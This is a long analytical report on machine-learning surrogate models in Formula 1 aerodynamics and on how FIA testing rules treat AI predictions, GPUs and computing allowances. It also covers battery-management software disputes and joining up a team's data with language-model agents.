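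The largest open collections of simulations are of road cars. DrivAerStar contains 12,000 simulations that include the engine bay and the air flowing through the cooling system. A Transolver network trained on 1,200 of them had an average error of 2.4%, according to *ShapeBench* (2026). That is twice the error of the same type of network on Dallara's car. However, the road cars came in three body styles, while the Dallara cars were versions of a single design, so the comparison doesn't show that racing cars are easier to predict.

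The CarBench benchmark uses another set, the 8,000 simulations of DrivAerNet++, to compare eleven surrogates on accuracy, efficiency and physical consistency, according to *PhysicsBench* (2026). Nerrise and colleagues object that such comparisons use only one set of simulations. A model can score well on them and still fail on cars outside that set.

### Unfamiliar shapes

Nerrise and colleagues took five surrogates trained on DrivAerML, a set of 500 simulations of one basic saloon with varied proportions, and tested them on other sets without further training. The surrogates' pressure errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.28 on the familiar saloons, from 0.79 to 1.27 on DrivAerNet++, which also covers fastbacks and estates, and from 0.58 to 1.11 on a set of SUVs. The surrogate with the lowest error on the familiar saloons had the highest on DrivAerNet++.

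The data differed in solver, turbulence model and air speed as well as shape. Nerrise and colleagues show mathematically that similar geometry cannot make up for such changes in the simulated physics. A Formula 1 team that keeps to one solver would probably see a smaller jump.

After a rule change as large as the one for 2026, a surrogate would still face a car unlike those it was trained on. Training it further on a few simulations of the new car may not work better than training a new surrogate from scratch. When Nerrise and colleagues tested this approach on four new sets of vehicles, it beat starting from scratch in fewer than half of the comparisons. With ten new simulations from DrivAerNet++, one of the networks had an error of 0.283 with either method.

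Further training also made the surrogates less accurate on the cars they had learned first. The same network's error on the original saloons rose from 0.27 to 0.56. Nerrise and colleagues reduced this loss by continuing to mix in old simulations that resembled the new cars, using them only when they pushed the network in the same direction as the new data. The error on the old saloons then rose only to 0.36, and the error on the new cars hardly changed. This would matter less to a racing team than to a carmaker with several models on sale, because the team no longer races last year's car.

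A surrogate that could flag its own doubtful predictions would be safer to use. One technique, conformal prediction, uses the errors on simulations kept out of the training to put a range around each new prediction. Engineers could run CFD whenever the range was too wide. Thumiger and colleagues list this among their next steps. But the technique's guarantee holds only while new designs resemble the old ones, so it is weakest for radical designs, where engineers most need a warning.

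### Separated flow, the wind tunnel and the track

Even a surrogate that matched CFD perfectly would repeat CFD's mistakes. The worst of these occur where the flow separates, meaning the air stops following a surface and leaves a churning pocket behind it. This happens behind the wheels and on a wing or diffuser that is too steep. RANS uses a simplified model of turbulence that is least reliable there. If the downforce of Dallara's diffuser levelled off because the air was starting to separate, which is a common cause, GIST and CFD could agree on the best angle and both be wrong.

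Surrogates add their own error here because they tend to smooth out abrupt changes. On the Dallara car, GIST predicted the vortex, a tight swirl of air, above the front splitter, but it underestimated the sharpest pressure changes there. Designers use vortices to steer air around the car, so a model that underestimates their strength could rank designs that rely on them too low.

Teams check simulations in a wind tunnel, where a scale model sits over a moving belt and instruments measure the forces on it. *ShapeBench* puts the simulation error against the wind tunnel at about 1% for the DrivAerStar dataset and typically more than 5% for earlier datasets. An error of 0.6% against CFD therefore means little unless one knows how far the CFD is from reality. The tunnel has limits too, since it tests a small model in smooth air, while the real car meets gusts and other cars' wakes, and its tyres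 bulge under load.

Teams make the last check at the circuit. In Friday practice, they fit frames of pressure probes behind the front wheels or the floor to see whether the air moves as predicted at the factory. Thumiger and colleagues want to use such data to correct GIST, by training it first on many simulations that take little compute and then on a few accurate measurements from the tunnel and the track, but they have not done so yet. The measurements are scarce and noisy, and pressure probes cover only a few points in the air, so the correction may be harder than the original training.

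Mercedes recently needed track time to make a new front wing work, even though the team had presumably simulated it thoroughly before building it. *How Mercedes got their front wing upgrade in the sweet spot* (Hughes and Piola, 2026) describes the wing as "temperamental". The team tried it in practice in Singapore and first raced it in Austin, where Antonelli won with it. The new wing divided its area differently among its three elements. On the old wing, the nose held the middle element, so only the top flap could flatten on the straights.

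### Cooling

The same methods apply to cooling. Neural Concept notes that the 2026 power units get about half their output from electricity, with a motor rated at 350 kW, and that the bodywork has to provide more cooling as a result. Larger openings let in more air but add drag and disturb the flow further back, so a team wants the smallest openings that will keep the car from overheating at the hottest race.

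A Formula 1 car at the minimum weight of 768 kg loses about 2.5 million joules of kinetic energy when it brakes from 300 to 80 km/h. Neural Concept says this takes less than two seconds, so the electric motor could recover at most 0.7 million joules. Air resistance removes some of the energy, and most of the rest becomes heat in the brakes. The ducts that cool the brakes also affect the wake of the front tyres, so engineers cannot design them for cooling alone.

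Dallara's simulations include a radiator, which the software treats as a porous block that resists airflow. Thumiger and colleagues plan to train GIST on this part of the data next, so that a designer could immediately see how much drag a change in cooling adds. For Mercedes, this may be a more promising use than another attempt at the front wing. Such a surrogate would help cooling and bodywork designers agree on a compromise without waiting hours for each simulation.

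### Mercedes' own use

Mercedes almost certainly uses surrogate models already. Fiedor (2025), in *Can AI make motorsport even faster?*, reports that James Allison, the team's technical director, confirmed that most teams use AI in some way and mentioned aerodynamics, race strategy and surrogate models. This is a second-hand account in a student newspaper, and it is more about the sport in general than about Mercedes. It doesn't name a specific model or report a model's error or any gain in lap time.

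Other teams' practices make it more plausible that Mercedes uses machine learning on the physics of its car. Four Formula 1 teams, including Williams, use Neural Concept's software, according to the company's *AI in Formula One*, which does not make clear whether Mercedes is one of the other three. Adrian Newey, who designed Aston Martin's 2026 car, regards machine learning as one of the sport's older tools, according to F1i's *Newey*. It would be odd for a team of Mercedes' size to have ignored it.

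No public evidence connects the team's 2026 titles with AI. *Allison elárulta, hogyan alapozta meg a Mercedes a 2026-os fölényét* (2026), from the Hungarian racing site F1VILÁG, reports that Mercedes won only seven of 92 races under the previous rules and attributes its recovery to several years of deliberate preparation for the new rules. Better surrogates may have been part of that preparation, but so may many other things.

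The team would therefore probably already be using surrogate models when Lee arrived. He could help most with questions that the published studies leave open and that involve machine learning as much as aerodynamics, such as how to tell when a prediction is unreliable, or how to combine thousands of simulations with a few hours of track measurements.

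## How the sport's rules treat AI

In May 2024 the Italian newspaper Corriere dello Sport asked Stefano Domenicali, chief executive of the company that runs Formula 1's commercial side, whether the sport should restrain AI before the teams already using it got too far ahead. According to *F1 not ready to regulate use of AI* (2024), he answered that the sport had promised to find out how much AI affects performance, "because we still don't know enough to intervene". By then teams were using AI in car design, race strategy and the analysis of sensor data. Luca Bortolotti, a machine learning engineer at Ferrari, believed that teams were also using it to analyse video of rivals' cars. Such video can show, for example, that a rival takes the same corner at the same speed with less steering, which indicates something about the car's balance.

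Domenicali later went a little further. Around a Salesforce event in London in 2026, he ruled out robot drivers for good and said the sport might need controls on AI spending so that all teams can spend roughly the same amount, according to TechRadar's *We need to think big, that's why we are here*. The article gives no figure or date for such controls, and Domenicali can't impose them alone because the FIA writes the rules.

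The FIA's rules already mention machine learning in at least one place, Article F4 of the Operational Regulations, which contains the aerodynamic testing restrictions. The latest 2026 version on the FIA's *Regulations* page at the end of July was Issue 09 of *Section F* (2026), dated 25 June. Its appendix lists no approved changes for 2027, 2028 or 2029. In October the FIA approved 2027 rules with 12 new pages on keeping Formula 1 staff and computers separate from a team's other businesses. *FIA imposes draconian rules on teams to stop cost cap exploitation* (Noble, 2026) describes those pages at length and mentions no change to the testing limits, so the figures below probably hold for 2027 too.

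### What a team may test

Each team gets a new allowance in each of the year's six testing periods, based on its position in the constructors' championship. The leading team gets 70% of the full allowance, and each place further down adds five percentage points, up to 115% for tenth place or lower and for new teams.

| Limit per testing period | Full allowance | 1st (70%) | 2nd (75%) | 10th or lower (115%) |
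|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind tunnel runs | 320 | 224 | 240 | 368 |
| Hours with the wind on | 80 | 56 | 60 | 92 |
| Hours occupying the tunnel | 400 | 280 | 300 | 460 |
| New test geometries in CFD | 2,000 | 1,400 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| Computing for CFD, in millions of units | 6 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 6.9 |

The FIA sets each team's testing allowance using the previous year's final position for the first three periods and the position at the end of the third period for the rest. Mercedes finished second in 2025, so it began 2026 on 75%. The third period ended on 21 June, a week after the seventh race. Mercedes had started the season strongly and was almost certainly leading by then, which would have cut its allowance to 70% for the rest of the year. As the 2026 champion, it will also start 2027 on 70% and stay there until 27 June if the FIA keeps the scale. If Lee starts in the new year, he will join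 the team with the smallest allowance in the sport. The teams at the bottom may test 64% more.

A test geometry is one fixed shape of the car or a part of it. In CFD, a team may change the car's ride height, roll, yaw and steering and the angle of its wing flaps without using another geometry. Almost any other change of shape counts as a new one. In the wind tunnel, a run starts when the air speed rises above 5 m/s and ends when it drops back below that. The shape must stay fixed during the run. The allowance averages 15 minutes of wind per run. The model can be at most 60% of full size.

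These limits don't apply to aerodynamic measurements on the real car at a race or an official test. A team may also run unlimited wind tunnel tests on radiators, provided it doesn't measure aerodynamic force. In CFD, changes deep inside the brake ducts don't need a new test geometry if their only purpose is cooling. A team could therefore collect training data on cooling fairly freely, but the radiator tests wouldn't measure drag, which the team must weigh against cooling.

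### Working out the computing allowance

The FIA measures the computing a simulation uses in allocation unit hours (AUh):

AUh = cores × seconds × GHz / 3,600

The first term is the number of processor cores the solver runs on. The second is the run's elapsed time in seconds, including the time the cores spend passing data to one another. The third is the highest clock speed the processors can reach during the run, so a team can't declare a slow speed and use a faster one. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Under this formula, one unit equals an hour on one core running at 1 GHz, although the FIA describes it simply as the equivalent of an hour on one core.

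A two-hour simulation on 2,000 cores at 3 GHz uses 2,000 × 7,200 × 3 / 3,600 = 12,000 units. Mercedes' 4.2 million units would allow 350 such runs in a testing period, or about 44 a week if the period lasts eight weeks. This fits Neural Concept's estimate that a team can complete tens of simulations a week. The tenth-placed team could run 575 simulations per testing period.

With simulations as detailed as this one, a team would reach its computing limit long before its limit on new geometries. If Mercedes tested every shape in six positions, as Dallara did with its endurance car, 350 runs would cover only 58 shapes. To test all 1,400 of its new geometries, it could use an average of only 3,000 units on each, or half an hour on the same machine.

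Running the Dallara study's 625 simulations to train a surrogate model would take 7.5 million units at 12,000 each, nearly two full periods of Mercedes' allowance. No team would use that much on training alone when it can reuse archived simulations.

Teams can also get more simulation from each unit by using a better-designed chip or faster solver software, because the formula counts clock speed but not how much work a core does per clock cycle. AI might also shorten each run, since the rules let a team change the solver's starting guess, and a surrogate's prediction could be much better than the usual one. It isn't publicly known whether any team does this, and the FIA forbids using such settings to imitate a change of shape.

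### Whether a prediction counts as a test

Article F4.4.1 divides a restricted simulation into three parts. Pre-processing sets up the mesh, the solver computes the flow, and post-processing turns the result into images and numbers, such as streamlines and pressures. The FIA's definition of post-processing includes "any form or application of machine learning, deep learning or artificial intelligence" that works from simulation results.

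Both of the FIA's CFD limits, one on the number of new geometries a team runs through the solver and the other on the computing the solver uses, apply only to the solver. So does the rule about declared hardware. On this reading, Mercedes could use a surrogate to predict the airflow around 10,000 new front wings on any computer, and only the few it then ran through the solver would count towards its allowance.

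The opposite reading starts from the definition of restricted testing in Article F4.1.2, which covers any "numerical simulation" of a Formula 1 car or part that a team uses to "measure, observe or infer" forces, pressures or the direction of the airflow. A team uses a surrogate to infer exactly these things from a digital shape. Post-processing also ordinarily means processing an existing flow solution, and a shape that has never been through the solver doesn't have one.

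Article F4.1.3 comes even closer to covering AI. It bars a team from using "boundary conditions or similar" to infer the effect of combining test geometries unless it counts a further geometry. Suppose Mercedes simulates its car with a new front wing, then with the old wing and a new floor. A surrogate model trained on both results predicts how the car would behave with both new parts. That prediction is an inference about a combination Mercedes hasn't simulated.

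Whether the ban covers neural networks depends largely on whether "or similar" extends to them from boundary conditions, the airflow that engineers impose at the edges of a simulation. The surrounding paragraphs deal with engineers who simulate one section of a car using airflow taken from a larger simulation, so the ban was probably aimed at teams that might mix sections from different cars. A trained network does something comparable by other means, and the FIA could reasonably argue that it wrote "or similar" for such cases.

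The better reading still seems to be that predictions don't count toward either limit. The FIA chose to name machine learning in the one definition that keeps it out of both. "Any form or application" is also very broad wording for a rule meant to cover only the tidying up of finished simulations. The strict reading also leads to an odd result. The limit includes only geometries that have been through the solver, so a team could count a prediction toward it only by running the simulation that the prediction was supposed to replace.

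Whether the CFD limits apply to a surrogate could depend on its type. The FIA defines a solver as a program that computes "the solution of the equations describing the flow". A physics-informed network trained on the Navier–Stokes equations alone, with no simulation data, fits this description fairly well, and a team would be unwise to assume that it is exempt. GIST, the network in the Dallara study, is more likely to be exempt because it learns from finished simulations. Models trained on wind tunnel measurements are harder to classify, because the sentence about AI appears only in the rules on CFD.

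The FIA could settle the matter without rewriting the article, because the general provisions of its 2026 rules allow it to issue binding or non-binding guidance and clarifications (FIA, 2026). No published guidance answers the question. The teams may well have a private answer, since they can ask the FIA directly, and Lee could then learn it when he joins.

Like the wording of the rules, the software that suppliers sell suggests that the FIA does not count every AI prediction as a test. Neural Concept's *Formula 1 multiple connected components and long range aerodynamic correlations* advertises that a design engineer can judge a change of shape "before a single mesh is built". The company's Formula 1 customers would be unlikely to buy the software if every prediction counted, but a supplier's advertising is not evidence of what the FIA has approved.

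### Simulations from outside the team

The limits would still apply if Lee left the simulations to Microsoft, his old employer. They cover a team's associates and contractors, any outside body that works on the team's behalf, and any outside body that runs a test "for its own purposes" and later gives the team the results. If Microsoft's researchers simulated a Formula 1 wing out of curiosity and passed the results to Mercedes, the work would count against Mercedes' allowance. The solver would also have to run on a machine that Mercedes had declared to the FIA, of a type that every other team could obtain.

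The rules also limit the results of a restricted test to the team that ran it, so each team has to rely on its own archive. This presumably stops a software company from training one surrogate model on the simulations of several teams and selling it to all of them.

Open collections of road-car simulations look safer, because a road car isn't a representation of a Formula 1 car. But the FIA also restricts any CFD that gives a team information about the airflow on its car. Taken literally, this could include a public set of simulated racing wings. The FIA could hardly count data that anyone can download against the CFD allowances of all eleven teams, though a team that commissioned such a set would find that harder to justify.

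A narrow exemption might help teams test a surrogate's reliability. A team may run unlimited simulations of a shape it first simulated more than 30 months ago, provided the purpose is to improve its CFD methods, the shape stays the same, and the work runs on the declared machines. A version of the 2026 car that Mercedes first simulated in early 2025 would become available in the second half of 2027. By then it would be badly out of date as a racing car, but still far closer to the current car than any design from the previous rules.

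### Factory shutdowns and penalties

Every team closes its factory for 14 days in July or August, or 13 if the race calendar is tight, and for nine days from 24 December. During these shutdowns, the FIA bans work by any "employee, consultant or sub-contractor" engaged in design, development or production. Lee's advisor title therefore wouldn't exempt him if he worked on the car. Advice on finance or regulation might be allowed, since it is hard to call design.

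During a shutdown, the team may maintain its computer networks and upgrade its CFD software, but it may not use those machines for "methodological development". Training a new surrogate model sounds very much like such development. Otherwise, a shutdown would be an attractive time to train one, because so much hardware is idle.

A team that exceeds a testing limit loses at least ten times the excess from its allowance for later periods. In the FIA's example, a team that makes 325 wind tunnel runs when its limit is 320 may make only 270 in the next period, and the FIA can punish it further.

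This penalty was designed for tests that take minutes or hours, and it would make no sense for predictions. If Mercedes had a surrogate assess 10,000 wings and the FIA counted each as a new test geometry, the team would be 8,600 over its limit without running the solver once. The penalty of ten times that excess, or 86,000 geometries, would wipe out its allowance of new geometries for more than ten years.

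### Graphics processors from 2028

For now, teams must run the solver entirely on ordinary processors (CPUs), not on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the world's AI computing. The FIA promises to introduce a rule allowing GPUs from 1 January 2028, but the June text doesn't include a draft of it.

*Ferrari says F1 rules still ban GPUs* (Dina, 2026) reports that Ferrari executive Lorenzo Giorgetti described the restriction as still in force at the GITEX technology fair in December 2026. The headline is broader than the rule, which covers the solver. Article F4 does not prevent a team from training or running a surrogate on GPUs.

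The FIA will need to decide how to count the new chips. A large GPU contains thousands of small cores, each of which does less than a CPU core. Under the present formula, a GPU with 15,000 cores at 2 GHz would use 30,000 units an hour, five times as much as the 2,000 CPU cores in the earlier example. It would use up Mercedes' whole allowance in 140 hours. If the FIA instead counted each GPU as a few CPU cores, the limit would allow far more simulations than teams run now.

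The choice also affects how valuable surrogates are, because simulations that take less compute reduce the need for predictions but supply more data to train on. This may be the most concrete regulatory work available to Lee, because the FIA has to write the rule during 2027, the year his contract would probably cover. Anyone who wants to influence the rule will need to know how solvers use GPUs and how quickly the hardware is improving.

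### Self-learning software in the power unit

The loudest argument about algorithms in 2026 was over the software that manages the new power unit's battery. The battery cannot run the electric motor at full power for a whole lap, so the software calculates where on the lap to use the energy and adjusts the plan when the driver departs from it. Drivers complained that it sometimes released power when they didn't want it.

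*F1 Drivers Lose Control* (The Judge and Hunt, 2026) collects the drivers' complaints. It appeared on a comment site that plainly dislikes the new rules, so its explanations need more caution than the drivers' own words. At the Japanese Grand Prix, Lando Norris of McLaren wanted to wait until after the last chicane to pass Lewis Hamilton's Ferrari. According to the article, Norris lifted off the accelerator to stay behind, the car began recharging, and when he touched the accelerator again the software released the car's full electric power. He passed Hamilton too early, ran out of battery and lost the place. "I don't want it to deploy, but I can't control it," he said.

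His teammate Oscar Piastri had similar trouble at Spa and objected to starting grids "decided by computers behaving or misbehaving". In Austria, Piastri had been slower than Norris on the straights in a nearly identical car, and the McLaren team principal, Andrea Stella, pointed to "self-learning elements" in the power unit. McLaren's power units come from Mercedes, whose own driver George Russell has also complained several times about losing speed on the straights to his teammate. The dispute therefore concerns Lee's prospective employer more than most teams, although the public accounts don't make clear who wrote the software or what "self-learning" means here. It could mean a neural network, or just a table of settings that the car updates after each lap.

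The Judge and Hunt argue that the software breaks the FIA's rule that "the driver must drive the car alone and unaided". That seems too strong, since automatic systems have controlled engines for decades and a literal reading would ban those too. The FIA also planned for some automation. Its single-seater director, Nikolas Tombazis, said in GrandPrix247's *Tombazis* (2025), published before the cars first raced, that the FIA didn't want to overburden drivers but had to leave them enough freedom to attack and defend. The Norris incident still fails that test, because the car attacked when its driver had decided to wait.

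Tombazis rejected a ban. As quoted by The Judge and Hunt, he argued that drivers with a simple on-off switch would use all their energy coming out of the corners and slow down even more later on the straight. He expected a planned change in the balance of the power unit to make things "a step better" but not solve the problem. The Judge and Hunt call this prediction bizarre because the change would give drivers less electric power, which is already scarce.

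The numbers support Tombazis. According to *F1 agrees gradual engine rule changes for 2027 and 2028* (2026), the combustion engine's output will rise from 400 to 420 kW in 2027, while the normal maximum from the electric motor will fall from 350 to 300 kW. The same stored energy will therefore last a sixth longer at full power. A car that runs out of battery will also lose less of its total power, about 42% in 2027 compared with 47% in 2026. In 2028 the combustion engine's output will rise to 450 kW and the loss will fall to 40%. Cars will also be able to recharge faster. These gains are modest, and the software will still make the decision. The World Motor Sport Council ratified the package in June, according to Formula 1's *FIA's WMSC ratifies F1 regulatory changes for 2027 and 2028* (2026).

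The FIA's response to an unpopular algorithm is a useful precedent. It changed the hardware so that the algorithm's choices would matter less, but kept the algorithm itself unchanged.

### The FIA's own use of AI

In 2024 Domenicali said the FIA was using AI in safety systems. *La FIA usará la IA y la supercomputación de AWS* (Plaza, 2026) reported on 28 October 2026 that the FIA had signed an agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS) to use supercomputing and AI to develop future Formula 1 regulations. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business and competes directly with Microsoft.

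*AI to help design future F1 cars after AWS becomes FIA partner* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the FIA is working on the rules for 2030, which could bring back V8 engines and introduce a new aerodynamic design. Its engineers want cars that can follow each other closely, so they must simulate two cars together, one in the other's wake, under many conditions. AWS lets them run thousands of simulations at once. They then train models on the results to choose which ideas deserve a full simulation, as teams do with surrogates. Sean Cartmale, a senior aerodynamicist at the FIA, said machine learning lets them assess more concepts "earlier and faster".

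Michael Aghataher, who heads motorsport at AWS and is selling the service, told Mitchell that the FIA can now get an answer in hours instead of the months it took with a wind tunnel. Most of that gain would come from running many simulations in parallel, which doesn't require AI. He also described an AI agent that receives a goal, such as reducing how much performance a car loses in another's wake, and works through thousands of possible designs and rules by itself. He presented this as where AWS is heading, and Mitchell doesn't report that the FIA uses such an agent.

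The agreement weakens the argument that the sport's regulators know too little to act. FIA engineers who train surrogates will learn how many simulations the models need, how far to trust their results and how much work they save. The engineers could also use surrogates to look for loopholes in a draft rule before the teams do, which would be valuable because a clever reading of the rules can decide a season.

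Mercedes can take part in this work because the FIA lets teams run simulations for future regulations outside their normal limits, provided it approves each one in advance and all teams receive the results. An advisor who understood both the machine learning and the politics could be useful there, although rivals could learn from the same results.

### What the FIA could do next

The sliding scale in Article F4 exists to help weaker teams catch up, but a champion with a good surrogate can make up for some of the tests it has lost. Counting predictions as tests would close this gap most directly, but it would be hard to enforce because a prediction takes seconds and leaves no wind tunnel model for an inspector to photograph. Predictions are also hard to define and count. A program may adjust a wing continuously in search of more downforce, and an engineer who looks at old results and guesses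 that a flap should be longer is also making a prediction. Motor Sport Magazine's *F1's 2026 development ban* points out that when the FIA banned early work on the 2026 cars, it could stop teams testing parts but not thinking about the rules or sketching designs. Using a surrogate falls somewhere between testing and thinking, and any limit the FIA set would encourage teams to build something just outside it.

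A disclosure requirement would be easier to write. Teams already report their wind tunnel and CFD work within 14 days of the end of each testing period, and keep the surface mesh of every simulated car for at least 24 months. The FIA could ask them to list their surrogate models, the training data and roughly how often they use the models. The FIA has just shown that it is willing to go much further. The 2027 rules on separating staff require teams to keep electronic access logs for three years, according to Noble, and *FIA introduces strict new rule to shut F1 budget cap loophole* (Coop, 2026) reports that the FIA will have explicit powers to inspect sites and forensically audit computer systems.

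Disclosure wouldn't make the racing fairer by itself, and the paperwork would burden small teams most. According to Noble, several teams resisted the 2027 rules. They would probably also resist handing over a description of their best software. But disclosure would provide the knowledge that Domenicali said was missing, and without it the FIA would be guessing at the effect of any stricter rule.

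The FIA could also limit the computing that teams use for AI. A limit on GPU hours would resemble the existing allowance, while a limit on spending would match what Domenicali has suggested and could be built into the cost cap. However, training a surrogate takes a lot of computing and using it takes very little, as with GIST on the diffuser. A cap on computing would therefore restrict how often teams retrain their models but barely reduce the number of designs they can assess. The FIA would also have to separate aerodynamics from other work done on the same chips, such as writing software or planning races, and decide how to treat models that a partner like Microsoft had trained for other customers before the team used them. Teams with the best machine-learning researchers would lose least, since they can do more with the same hardware.

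The case for leaving AI unrestricted is stronger than it may seem, because the current rules already restrain surrogates indirectly by limiting the simulations they learn from. The sliding scale applies to this training data too, so the tenth-placed team can collect 64% more than the champion. Predictions also cost less than wind tunnel models, which should suit poorer teams. The risk is that the team with the largest data archive and the best people gains an advantage that grows each year with the archive. A big rule change like the one in 2026 removes part of this advantage, but the next isn't due until 2030.

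Disclosure looks the most likely first step, since the FIA has already accepted the idea of inspecting teams' computers and would give up very little by trying it. Counting predictions looks the least likely, at least until somebody finds a way to enforce it. Mercedes gets only 70% of the normal allowance, so it has more to gain than any other team from predictions that don't count against that allowance, and it would lose the most if the FIA began to count them. Lee's advice on how the FIA might govern AI is therefore unlikely to begin with a request to clarify the rules' wording.

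## Joining up data across a racing team

Lee's second goal is to break down the barriers between departments and their data silos. The physics work depends on this, because a surrogate model can combine simulations with track measurements only if engineers know that both describe the same part.

### What a team records and who keeps it

Mercedes has not published an account of how it stores its data. The way racing teams usually divide their work suggests an arrangement roughly like this, with engine tests at Brixworth, where Mercedes builds its power units:

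| Data | Likely holder | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Race and performance engineers | Car, session and time |
| CFD and wind tunnel results | Aerodynamics department | Geometry or run number |
| Factory tests of strength, wear and engines | Test engineers | Rig and test number |
| Parts records | Design office, workshop and stores | Drawing and serial number |
| Accounts | Finance department | Order, supplier and budget |

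Each label suits the people who use it, but none of them appears in all five rows.

Telemetry gets most of the publicity. According to Microsoft, each Mercedes car carries more than 400 sensors and generates over 1.1 million data points per second. That averages about 2,750 readings per sensor per second, though rates must vary widely because vibration changes much faster than coolant temperature.

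Williams described its data differently some years earlier. Graeme Hackland, then the team's chief information officer, cited 300 sensors, 1,000 channels and 800 gigabytes per race weekend in *Inside the tech set-up at ROKiT Williams Racing*, an undated interview from MITA, Malta's government IT agency. A channel is one stream of values. A single sensor can feed several channels, and software can calculate more from those.

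The two sets of figures don't show which team measures more, because neither source explains what its figure includes. If each data point takes up four bytes, a Mercedes car produces about 16 gigabytes an hour, so two cars running for five hours each would produce about 160 gigabytes in a weekend. That is a fifth of the older Williams figure, but Williams may have included video or processed files in its total.

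A laptop could store 160 gigabytes. Connecting the data is harder, because a pressure reading from a front wing means little unless someone also knows which wing was on the car.

### How silos arise

Data silos usually begin with sensible decisions. Aerodynamicists choose software suited to airflow, accountants choose software suited to invoices, and nobody checks whether the two can exchange records. Spreadsheets that engineers start in a hurry during the season can stay in use for years. Teams also have good reason to limit access to data, because a designer who leaves for Ferrari takes along whatever they have learned. Careful labelling takes time for the person who records the data and mostly helps somebody else months later.

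The sport's rules also create some gaps in the data. FIA rules let a team run a car on a dynamometer, a rig that puts a load on the engine, without using up its aerodynamic testing allowance. But the team must leave off the front and rear wings, and it may not log any sensor that can measure the pressure or direction of the air outside. Airflow data is therefore missing from these sessions because of the rules, not a fault, and it would be a mistake for software to fill the gap with estimates.

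Other parts of the same rules require teams to link their records. A team must photograph each wind tunnel run, stamp the image with the run's starting time to within a second and link it to the other data from the run. It must give the surface mesh of each simulated car a unique identifier, so that an inspector can trace every airflow result back to the shape that produced it. It must also describe each new shape clearly enough for the FIA to see what changed. Aerodynamics may therefore be the best-labelled part of a team's data. But these testing rules don't require a team to link a simulated wing to the physical wing on the car, or to the bill for making it.

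Parts records seem to need more checking by hand. The FIA lets staff count stock for the accounts during the winter shutdown, provided they put every item back where they found it.

### Following one part from drawing to invoice

Suppose Mercedes designs a new flap for its front wing and wants to know after three races whether it was worth the money. The design office has released it as revision C of a drawing. The aerodynamicists know it by a CFD geometry number and several wind tunnel run numbers. The workshop has made six copies, each with a serial number, and test engineers have bent each one to check its stiffness. At the circuit, mechanics fit the third copy to Antonelli's car on Friday and swap it for the fifth on Saturday. The telemetry records the car, the time and the loads, but not which flap was fitted. Finance has invoices for carbon fibre and a record of machine hours.

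To connect all this, the team needs a list showing which drawing, geometry, test runs, serial numbers and orders belong together. It also needs a record of which copy was on which car, and when. The second record matters most because nothing else links the flap to the telemetry. If a mechanic replaces a damaged flap with an old revision B and nobody updates the record, the team will credit revision C with the old flap's performance. The team could then miss a real improvement, and a surrogate trained on the data would learn the error.

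The recorders' clocks must also agree. At 300 km/h a car travels 83 metres in a second, so a half-second difference between two recorders shifts a reading by about 42 metres, which can move it from the straight into the braking zone. The FIA's one-second standard is good enough for matching a photograph to a wind tunnel run, but far too loose for telemetry. Time zones cause larger errors. When Mercedes raced in Singapore in October, the circuit was seven hours ahead of Brackley, so "Friday evening" in a factory note could mean Saturday morning at the track.

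Units and scale are easy to get wrong as well. The rules limit wind tunnel models to 60% of full size and the air speed to 50 m/s. Aerodynamic force grows with area and with the square of speed, so for the same air density and the same coefficients

F(car) = F(model) × (1/0.6)² × (V(car)/V(model))²

If the flap adds 20 newtons of downforce to the model at 50 m/s, it should add about 109 newtons to the real car at 70 m/s, roughly the weight of 11 kg. An analyst who corrects for speed but forgets the scale gets 39 newtons and might reject a good flap.

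Costs need a common definition too. Suppose the six flaps cost £60,000 in materials and labour, and the mould cost another £30,000. If finance recorded the mould under tooling, each flap would appear to cost £10,000 instead of £15,000. It would then look misleadingly cheap next to an older flap whose price included the mould.

Access rights are the hardest to match. Race engineers don't need to see their colleagues' wages, and accountants don't need the exact shape of the wing, yet the joined record contains both. Giving everyone full access would let a departing engineer copy the history of the whole car, but applying the strictest limit to the entire record would leave hardly anyone able to use it. A sensible compromise is to set permissions field by field, so that an engineer can see the flap's total cost but not whose hours went into it.

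Even if every link is correct, the record shows only what happened while the flap was on the car. To find out whether the flap caused a change, engineers would compare loads at the same speed and ride height, ideally with two versions run on the same day.

### What language models and agents add

An ordinary database answers exact questions well. If the tables are in order, it can list every session in which revision C of a part ran and calculate the average load on the front axle at 250 km/h. It is much worse at handling what people write, because they refer to the same part in different ways. A mechanic's note might call it "the new flap", a driver might complain about "the Austin wing", and a failure report might use the serial number.

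A language model can connect these descriptions, at least provisionally. It can also turn an engineer's question into a database query, so that somebody in the design office can use telemetry without learning how the race engineers organise it. For written records, the software usually converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model to answer from.

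Asked about the flap, an agent (a language model that can use other software over many steps) could look up the six serial numbers, find the sessions, retrieve the loads, correct the scale of the wind tunnel results and draw a graph. It could also write much of the code that connects one department's system to another's, which used to be a large part of the cost of such projects. For a one-year contract, this may be AI's most useful contribution to the second goal.

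The worst errors look like normal answers. An agent might match flaps to telemetry by car and date alone, and count Saturday's laps for both the flap that was removed and the one that replaced it. The query would run without a warning, and the graph would look fine. If the fitting record is missing, a model may treat the newest part as the one that stayed on the car. This is usually correct, so the exceptions are hard to catch.

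Searching by meaning has a different weakness, in that it can miss relevant reports. An engineer who asks whether the flap has ever cracked needs all of them, but the search might return only the ten closest passages out of forty. If the passage that records the crack calls it a "split along the trailing edge" and ranks eleventh, the model may wrongly answer no. An agent that can edit records is riskier still, because if it merges two part numbers in the master list by mistake, every later analysis of those parts will contain the error.

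Teams can reduce these risks by running the calculations in the database and having the model show its query and the records it used. People should approve any change to the master list. Mercedes could also test an agent on a hundred questions its engineers have already settled, including some where the correct answer is that nobody recorded the data. Lee did similar testing with GPT-4 before its release.

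### The partnership with Microsoft

Mercedes had begun some of this work before Lee became involved. On 22 January 2026 it announced a multi-year partnership with Microsoft, whose cloud computing service, Azure, would supplement the team's own computers at the factory and the circuit. The announcement says Azure will be used for simulation, performance analysis, race strategy models and "cross-team analytics". The last is closest to Lee's second goal, though the announcement doesn't explain the term.

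The team was already using two other Microsoft products, Microsoft 365 and GitHub, and planned to use them more. Microsoft 365 is office software for documents, email and meetings, and programmers use GitHub to store and review code. The two probably hold many of the notes and programs needed to join up the team's data.

The announcement lists "simulation" but doesn't specify which simulations Mercedes meant to move to Azure. Teams must run their CFD solvers on declared machines with identical processors, so they can't use whatever is free in the cloud that day. Azure's flexibility suits race strategy simulations better, since the CFD limits don't cover them.

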